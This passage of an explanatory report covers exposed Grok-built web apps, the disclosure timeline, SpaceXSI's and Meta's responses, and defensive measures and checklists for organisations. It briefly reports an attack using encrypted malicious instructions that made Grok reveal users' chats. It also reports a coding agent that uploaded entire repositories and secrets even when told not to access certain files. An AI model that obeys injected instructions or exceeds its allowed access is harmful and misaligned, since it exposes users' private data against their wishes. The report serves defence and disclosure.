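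Coverage up to 13 November mentions no regulator that had opened a case about the Grok apps or received a breach report. This is weak evidence that none had, because the shortest reporting deadline had barely passed and organisations often report breaches to regulators privately. The US health department publishes a list of reported breaches, but only those affecting 500 or more people, so a report about one intensive-care patient would not appear on it.

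## How Claroc disclosed the problem and what SpaceXSI did

Claroc published its findings two days after it first wrote to SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI took down the 24 apps made by its own staff and X's. Reports up to 13 November mention no action on the other apps.

### From the first report to publication

Cornelißen reports that Claroc wrote to the address in SpaceXSI's security.txt file, which tells researchers where to send security reports, on Sunday, 8 November. According to Januschewsky, when no reply came, someone from Claroc tagged Elon Musk and Matt Palmer, a manager for Grok, on X.

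| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 8 November | Claroc sends its first report to SpaceXSI |
| Date not reported | Claroc tags Musk and Palmer on X |
| Monday, 9 November | Claroc reports 22 more staff apps |
| Tuesday, 10 November | Claroc publishes and starts writing to affected organisations |
| By 12 November | SpaceXSI has taken down the 24 staff apps |

The 22 apps come from Popular AI's account. As the total was 24, the first report presumably included the other two.

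Cornelißen writes that SpaceXSI had not answered Claroc by the time of publication, although it did give a statement to a journalist. Somebody at the company had probably seen Claroc's list, because SpaceXSI removed the same 24 apps that Claroc had counted. The accounts don't include the day of the removal, so it is unclear whether the private reports or the publicity prompted it.

### The apps that stayed online

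Cornelißen and Popular AI both write that SpaceXSI took down the 24 apps, while 凤凰网 mentions the removal without saying who was responsible. Cornelißen adds that the company left the other open apps online. Januschewsky attributes the same claim to Claroc and writes that these included the hospital and fire department apps and the timesheet with the passwords. Popular AI says only that, as of 12 November, nobody had confirmed that the other apps were secure. Claroc could have checked by reloading the addresses, but it is unclear how many it reloaded. Some makers had probably closed their own apps after seeing the news.

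SpaceXSI had a good reason not to close all the open apps at once. Claroc estimated that about 32,000 of them contained nothing sensitive, and many of those apps' makers wanted visitors. Closing them all might also have left the fire department without its shift board during a shift.

Messaging the makers would not have had that drawback. Every app is tied to an account, so SpaceXSI could have told everyone whose app was set to "Anyone with the link" that strangers might find it, without looking at any app's contents. It could also have preselected "Only you" for new apps, which would not have affected existing ones.

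Januschewsky, citing the news site The Decoder, writes that the company had not even promised to contact the apps' makers. That left Claroc to contact them, but it can write only to people it can identify from an app's contents. It had identified 30 organisations outside SpaceXSI and X, but estimated that 650 to 800 apps held private data. Even if each of the 30 had five such apps, Claroc's letters would have covered only about a fifth of those apps. An organisation that got a letter would still have had to find out which employee could close the app. For a European hospital, the letter could also start the 72-hour period for reporting a breach.

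Accounts published up to 13 November mention no new default for customers and no official post from SpaceXSI about the findings. Later changes may have gone unreported, especially a new default, because only people publishing an app would see it.

### Coordinated disclosure and its usual deadlines

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately reports a problem to whoever can fix it, and the two sides try to agree on when to publish. The company gets time to fix the problem before attackers learn of it, and the coming publication gives it a reason to hurry. The main alternative is full disclosure, where the researcher publishes everything immediately.

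Claroc first reported the problem privately but received no reply, so it had nobody to agree a publication date with. Researchers commonly set a deadline in case a company doesn't respond. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not the company has fixed the problem. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The table shows when these periods would have ended for Grok, counting from 8 November.

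| Practice | Waiting period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, standard | 90 days | 6 February 2027 |
| CERT Coordination Center | 45 days | 23 December 2026 |
| Claroc's own interval for Muse | 10 days | 18 November 2026 |
| Project Zero, flaw already in use | 7 days | 15 November 2026 |
| Claroc's interval for Grok | 2 days | 10 November 2026 |

Two days is very short by these standards, and one of them was a Sunday. But the longer periods are meant mainly for software flaws, where a company has to write and test a fix and its customers then have to install it. The CERT Coordination Center also allows earlier publication in unusual cases, such as when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

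Researchers who find an open database usually tell the owner, wait until the data is no longer accessible, and then publish. This can take less than a day if the owner responds, so publishing two days after telling the owner would not be unusual. Claroc, however, published while most of the apps were still open. It could hardly have waited for all of them to close, because they had thousands of makers and Claroc did not know who most of them were.

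### The case for publishing quickly

Strangers could already reach the records. Claroc had also described its search method in the Muse report of 18 October, so for three weeks anyone who read that report could have tried the same search on grok.me. Staying silent about Grok would therefore have concealed less than staying silent about a newly discovered flaw.

Makers also did not need to install anything and could take an app offline within seconds of learning about the problem. SpaceXSI was silent, so publicity was the only way to reach makers Claroc could not identify.

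A longer wait would help only if SpaceXSI used the time, and Claroc had some reason to doubt that it would. In June 2026, researchers had told xAI about an attack that used encrypted malicious instructions to make Grok reveal users' chats and other personal information. The attack still worked when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared on 20 August, at least seven weeks later. The comparison is weak because nobody has found a general fix for attacks of this kind, whereas changing a preselected option is easy.

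### The case for waiting

From the published report, attackers could learn which domain to search and that some of the apps there held passwords and medical records. They could start that evening, but a nurse who had made a ward rota in September might not hear about the report for weeks, if ever.

Claroc limited this risk by withholding the names of the 30 organisations. Without the names, a searcher would have had to collect the addresses, load the apps and sort the few valuable ones from thousands of games and calculators. This would take a lot of work by hand, but much less with a program.

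The short interval also left SpaceXSI only one full working day to respond. That was enough to answer an email and take down a list of apps, but perhaps not to change the publishing screen on the web and in the phone apps, or to prepare a message to tens of thousands of makers. Another week would have shown whether the company intended to do either.

A partial announcement might have been a compromise. Since 2025, Project Zero has publicly named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but held back the technical details. This would have worked less well for Grok, because anyone who remembered the Muse report could have guessed the details from the product's name.

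Claroc's decision to publish quickly is easier to defend than the order in which it told people. It began writing to the affected organisations on 10 November, the day it published, so a hospital had little or no time to close its app before the story was out. If Claroc had also written to them on 8 November, they would have had two days' warning without delaying the report. Claroc may still have been working out whose data it had found, and each additional letter made an early leak more likely. Even so, a few hours' warning would have been worth some risk of a leak to protect an intensive-care patient's results.

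Claroc's business also gave it a reason to publish before anyone else did, though there is no evidence that this determined the date.

### How Claroc limited its own testing

According to Popular AI, Claroc says it changed data only in its own two test apps, did not use the passwords it found, and did not sign in to anyone else's apps.

These limits matter most for the contractor's timesheet, which contained 18 passwords. The researchers could read them without bypassing any barrier, but using one would have meant posing as an employee. Claroc could also warn the contractor without knowing whether the passwords worked.

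Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which must be done in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy does not bind courts in other countries or prevent a company from suing, so researchers also protect themselves by staying out of accounts and leaving data alone.

Reading real records, such as the intensive-care patient's results, still intruded on people's privacy. Claroc could have avoided this by counting the open apps and publishing only the results from its own two apps, but readers would not have known whether the open apps held anything worse than games. The accounts of its method do not say whether it limited the intrusion by reading only enough to classify each app and deleting any copies afterward.

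### Meta and the Muse links

Claroc reported the Muse problem on 8 October through Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting flaws, according to AiSeek's *Meta pauses Muse chat sharing; all 40 pages checked return errors* (2026). Claroc published its findings ten days later. Meta had suspended the sharing feature by 20 October, Washenko reported in Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (2026). Slashdot added that Meta was considering changes to the feature.

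Claroc then reloaded 40 shared pages that it had opened earlier without signing in. All 40 returned errors. AiSeek's Japanese edition dates this check to 20 October.

Forty pages is a small sample of the more than 6,800 that Claroc had found. If 7% of those pages, or nearly 500, had still been open, a random check of 40 would have had about a one in twenty chance of finding no open pages. But Meta had turned off one feature for everyone, which makes it less likely that only some of the pages were closed.

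Singleton's statement on 22 October that Muse had disabled sharing "immediately" seems fair if measured from when Claroc published. But Claroc had told Meta ten days before that, and both Singleton's post and Slashdot's summary imply that Meta suspended sharing only after publication. Meta may have been working on a fix in the meantime, but the private report had led to no visible change in ten days, whereas publication led to a complete shutdown in about two days. This may have influenced how long Claroc waited before publishing about Grok, although its reasons for the shorter interval have not appeared in the coverage.

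Meta's response was much broader than SpaceXSI's and cut off harmless conversations along with sensitive ones. This was easier to justify for Muse because a user whose link stopped working could still copy the text into an email. If SpaceXSI had done the same, teams that rely on a Grok app every day would have lost a working tool.

Closing a Grok app fixes the exposure more completely than closing a Muse page, because a Grok address made of four random words reveals almost nothing to a stranger afterward. Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) reports that the Muse addresses, with their titles, stayed on record.

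### The code uploads of July 2026

In July, SpaceXSI, then called SpaceXAI, had responded more broadly to the separate privacy problem with its command-line coding agent. A security researcher reported on the weekend of 11-12 July that the agent was sending entire code repositories to company-controlled storage on Google Cloud, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). A repository is a project's code folder with a record of earlier versions.

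According to OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-written summary, the agent uploaded that record too, even when users had told it not to access certain files. Including the record made the uploads more serious because earlier versions of the code can still contain a password that a programmer removed a year ago. Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026) quotes a user who ran the agent in their home directory and saw it upload their documents, photos, password manager database and SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers.

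The company took three steps within days, although Willison had seen no official explanation of why the agent uploaded so much. They did different things for users:

- **It disabled the uploads.** This protected files from then on but did nothing about those the company already had.
- **It promised to delete the data.** Musk wrote that everything users had uploaded would be "completely and utterly deleted". Outsiders cannot check this. Axios notes that deletion does not remove the risk from the earlier exposure, so developers might need to replace their keys and passwords anyway.
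- **It published the agent's source code.** The code is still public on SpaceXAI's page on GitHub. Programmers can read it to see what the agent sends from a user's computer, but it doesn't show what the company did with files it had already received.

The table compares this with the two cases that Claroc reported.

| | Code uploads, July | Muse links, October | Grok apps, November |
|---|---|---|---|
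| Who could get the data | The company | Anyone who found the link | Anyone who found the address |
| What the company stopped | Uploads for all users | Sharing for all users | Access to 24 staff apps |
| What it said publicly | It would delete the data | A "design flaw" had exposed links | Apps are private until makers share them |

The July problem was simpler to fix because the company's own program was sending the files, and few users would have missed the uploads. In November, many makers wanted their apps to stay public, so a single change for everyone would have harmed some of them. This helps explain why SpaceXSI did not close all the apps, but not why it had not promised to warn the makers.

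## Which safeguards would have prevented which exposures

Apps can expose data in several ways, and a measure that prevents one may do nothing about another. Four cases cover most of what Claroc described or tested:

- **Left open:** a nurse publishes a ward rota without looking at the sharing setting.
- **Forwarded:** the nurse chooses "Anyone with the link" for four colleagues, and one of them sends the link to someone outside the hospital.
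- **Faulty sign-in:** a customer list admits anyone with a Google account.
- **Passwords in code:** a timesheet sends every employee's password to each visitor's browser.

The table shows whether each measure would have stopped strangers from accessing the data. "Partly" means the measure would have helped only for a while or only against some people.

| Measure | Left open | Forwarded | Faulty sign-in | Passwords in code |
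|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Platform** | | | | |
| "Only you" as the default | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Random token in the path | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Warning about sensitive data | Partly | Partly | Probably not | Partly |
| Links that expire | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Employer's ban on public sharing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **Maker** | | | | |
| "Invited users" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
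| Membership check on the server | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No secrets in browser code | No | No | No | Yes |

No single measure covers all four cases. "Invited users" comes closest, assuming it works as its name suggests. It would have kept strangers from downloading the timesheet's script, but employees could still have read one another's passwords. A membership check would not have helped with the timesheet, because the server can't distinguish a stranger who signs in with Ana's password from Ana. Combining "Invited users" with code that contains no secrets would have covered every case in the table.

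### A private default

If Grok had preselected "Only you", the nurse who never looked at the setting would have published a rota that nobody else could open. The default would not have prevented the exposure through the forwarded link, because the nurse in that case chose the link option deliberately. The customer list and the timesheet would have stayed private until their makers shared them with colleagues. After that, their exposure would have depended on which sharing option the makers chose.

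Making "Only you" the default would add a step for people who want visitors. Claroc estimated that about 32,000 of the open apps contained nothing sensitive. If each of their makers had needed five extra seconds to change the setting, the total would have been about 44 hours. That seems worthwhile even if the new default had kept only a few hundred apps with internal data closed. SpaceXSI could spare most game makers this step by preselecting "Only you" just for apps with a database or a connector, but this might miss an app like the timesheet, whose sensitive data was in the script.

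A private default also needs an easy way to give colleagues access. According to Cornelißen, Muse could share conversations only by link, so recipients could read them only on a public page. Grok already has an "Invited users" option, and its publishing screen could include a field for colleagues' email addresses.

### A random token in the path

SpaceXSI could keep a separate hostname for each app and put the secret in the URL path, which DNS lookups do not include. Twenty random characters from an alphabet of 64 would reach the 120 bits that Tennison's guide recommends, since each character adds six bits.

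The server would then have to refuse every request without the token, including requests for scripts and records. Otherwise someone who found the hostname in an archive could skip the first page and ask for the data directly.

This would have hidden the apps from Claroc's search, but anyone with the link could still have opened them. Cornelißen recommends putting identifiers in the path and leaving titles out of the address. He adds that real protection requires a sign-in, an expiry date or a token that the owner can revoke.

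Long tokens make addresses hard to remember or read aloud, so a public game should keep its short name. Employers who search DNS archives for apps their staff have published would also find little if the token is in the path. That is probably acceptable, because strangers searching the same archives would find little too.

### Warnings and expiry dates

Grok writes each app's code, so it could check the code for passwords before publishing. GitHub has run a similar check since 2024, blocking uploads to public projects by default if they contain recognisable access keys. An invented password such as "sunflower7" has no fixed format, but a list with the label "password" next to each name is easy to spot.

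Personal data is harder to catch, because a patient database may be empty when its maker publishes the app and fill up over the following weeks. SpaceXSI would have to scan customers' records repeatedly to find it, which would itself intrude on their privacy. If the scan wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless apps, about 1,600 makers would get a needless warning, and people who see too many of those stop reading them. The maker of the customer list would probably dismiss even a correct warning, because the app appeared to have a working sign-in.

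A clearer label would take almost no work to add. Cornelißen suggests that a sharing dialog should say that anyone with the link can see the content, even without an account. Grok's label could also say that strangers may be able to find the link. This might have dissuaded the nurse who chose the link with only four colleagues in mind.

Expiry dates limit how long a mistake lasts. Suppose every public link had stopped working after 30 days and nobody had renewed one. Grok Build had been open to all plans for 83 days when Claroc published its report. If makers had published at a steady rate over that time, the share still open would have been:

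30 ÷ 83 = 36%

With expiry, roughly 13,000 apps would have been open instead of 35,578. That number would have been higher if publishing had sped up over the autumn, and renewals would also have raised it, because makers would have renewed the apps they still used. Those could include the worst exposures, such as a ward rota that staff open every day. Expiry works better for a proposal or a one-off report. It does not protect passwords that someone copied on the day the app was published.

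### An employer's ban on public sharing

Office software already gives employers this kind of control. Microsoft lets administrators of its SharePoint file service turn off links that work for anyone, or make them expire, and Google lets administrators stop staff from sharing files outside the organisation.

A similar control in Grok would have prevented the first two cases for company accounts. In the customer list case, it would have stopped outsiders from reaching the faulty sign-in, but every employee of the firm could still have joined the sales team. The control would also have been stronger than the "Only you" default that SpaceXSI says it uses for its own staff, because staff can change that setting. A ban would have kept the 24 staff apps closed if their makers had used company accounts.

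The marketing department would need an exception to publish a landing page, and someone has to handle such requests. If approval takes a week, employees may turn to personal accounts, where the ban doesn't apply.

Blocking a service on office computers is a cruder measure. Cornelißen reports that Claroc advised organisations unsure whether their staff used Muse to block its domains on managed devices. Doing the same with grok.me would discourage new apps, but apps that staff had already published would stay open. Strangers could still see the rota, and the hospital's security team could not open it on managed devices to check what was exposed.

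### The maker's choices

For apps with internal data, Cornelißen advises "Invited users" or "Only you". Januschewsky tells businesses to set internal apps to "Only you", which is safer but doesn't work for a rota that a dozen nurses need. With "Invited users", someone has to add temporary nurses and remove colleagues who leave. Nurses often have good reason to forward a link, so if getting an invitation takes too long, the maker will be tempted to go back to the public link.

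The platform's "Invited users" setting has an advantage over a membership check inside the app, because SpaceXSI has to get the setting right only once for all apps on the platform. Grok writes a new membership check for each app, and AI models often get such checks wrong. A maker who can use the setting should therefore not rely on the app's own sign-in alone.

Some apps still need their own access check. A shop whose customers register themselves can't invite each one by name, and a timesheet app has to show managers everyone's hours but employees only their own. Most of the added work is testing, since the maker has to try the app as several users.

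Secrets can be kept out of browser code without inconveniencing visitors. The contractor could have used Google sign-in with a working membership check, so the app would have had no passwords to store. Keys for other services belong in the separate store that Grok provides.

### Defaults at other app builders

Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify apparently did not make apps private by default before the Red Access survey of May 2026, as Tech Jack Solutions noted. Replit's tool for finding risky apps is useful to an employer with hundreds of them, but someone has to look for the problem after publication, whereas a private default works without anyone having to check.

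Any of the four may have changed its default since May. An employer can check by publishing a blank app from the kind of account its staff use and noting which option is already selected. This check is worth repeating every few months, because Grok's sharing options changed between August and November.

### Official guidance

Government guidance from 2025 supports several of these measures, though none of the three documents below is aimed at people who build apps by describing them in a chat.

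The British government's voluntary Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, asks companies that sell software to other organisations to make it secure by default. A publishing screen that preselects the widest audience fits poorly with the code, at least when the customer is a business.

In January 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI added passwords and keys written into code to their list of bad practices for software makers. The list is non-binding and is meant mainly for software used in critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and fire departments.

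NIST's 2025 guidelines on digital identity, written for federal agencies, require services to store passwords only as salted hashes. (A salt is a random value added to each password before hashing, so identical passwords get different hashes.) Services must also make users change a password if there is evidence that someone else has it. The timesheet would have violated the first requirement, and Claroc's discovery would have triggered the second.

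### Finding an organisation's apps

According to Cornelißen, Claroc recommends that organisations find out which AI app builders their staff use, search passive DNS for those builders' domains, and open the results in a private browser window. For Grok, this search returns tens of thousands of names, many of them random words, so a hospital could not tell from the list which apps were its own.

The hospital's own DNS logs, if it keeps them, are a better place to start. They contain only the domain names that devices on its network looked up, perhaps a few dozen under grok.me. In a talk at an OWASP conference in Vienna, Shanabhag (2026) demonstrated how security teams can find unapproved AI-built apps through DNS, hosting data and TLS, the encryption that protects web connections. The logs will miss an app that nurses open only at home, so the hospital should also ask its staff. Staff are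 more likely to answer honestly if the hospital promises not to punish anyone who comes forward.

### Checking each app

The steps below combine Claroc's advice with the checks in Popular AI. If a page shows patient records or passwords, the maker should note the time and what was visible, restrict the app at once, and then continue with the steps.

1. **List the published apps.** Record who made each one, what data it holds and who needs it. Include old test versions, which may contain real records.
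2. **Open each app while signed out.** A private browser window works because it does not use the existing sign-in. A login form is fine at this stage, but a staff list is not.
3. **Sign in with an uninvited account.** A spare Google account that belongs to nobody on the team would have revealed the fault in Claroc's customer list within a minute. Only do this with apps the organisation owns.
4. **Check that the server refuses the data as well as the page.** While signed in as a team member, open the browser's developer tools and find the address that supplies the records. Then open that address in the private window. The server should refuse, usually with a 401, or with a 403 if it recognises the visitor but does not allow access. Someone with technical knowledge should also try to change an invented record from the uninvited account.
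5. **Search the code for secrets.** Look through the scripts in the developer tools for "password", "key", email addresses and the names of a few real employees. If someone exported the code to GitHub, search its earlier versions too.
6. **Restrict or unpublish the app.** Choose "Invited users" if colleagues still need it, and unpublish it if nobody does. Then repeat steps 2 to 4 to make sure that the change worked.
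7. **Change every exposed password and key, on every account that uses it.** Do this after closing the app and removing the old passwords from its code, because otherwise the new ones could end up in the same script.

Checking a simple app might take 15 minutes, so a hospital with 40 apps would need about ten hours. It should start with the apps that hold patient or staff data and leave quizzes until last.

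If an open app held personal data, the notes from the first steps will also help the organisation decide whether it has to report a breach.

### What remains after unpublishing

Unpublishing a page doesn't recover data that visitors have already received, and some may have saved the records or taken screenshots. Search engines and public page scanners can also hold copies, as one scanner did with pages from Muse. The owner has to ask each service to remove its copy.

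Grok's "remix" option could create another kind of copy. If a stranger remixed the timesheet while it was open, the new app may contain the same script with the same passwords, at an address the contractor does not know. Unpublishing the original would probably not affect the new app.

The hostname also stays in DNS archives, where a name chosen by the maker might identify a client or a project. If the maker later republishes the app at the same address and selects "Anyone with the link", strangers can find it through the old archive entry.
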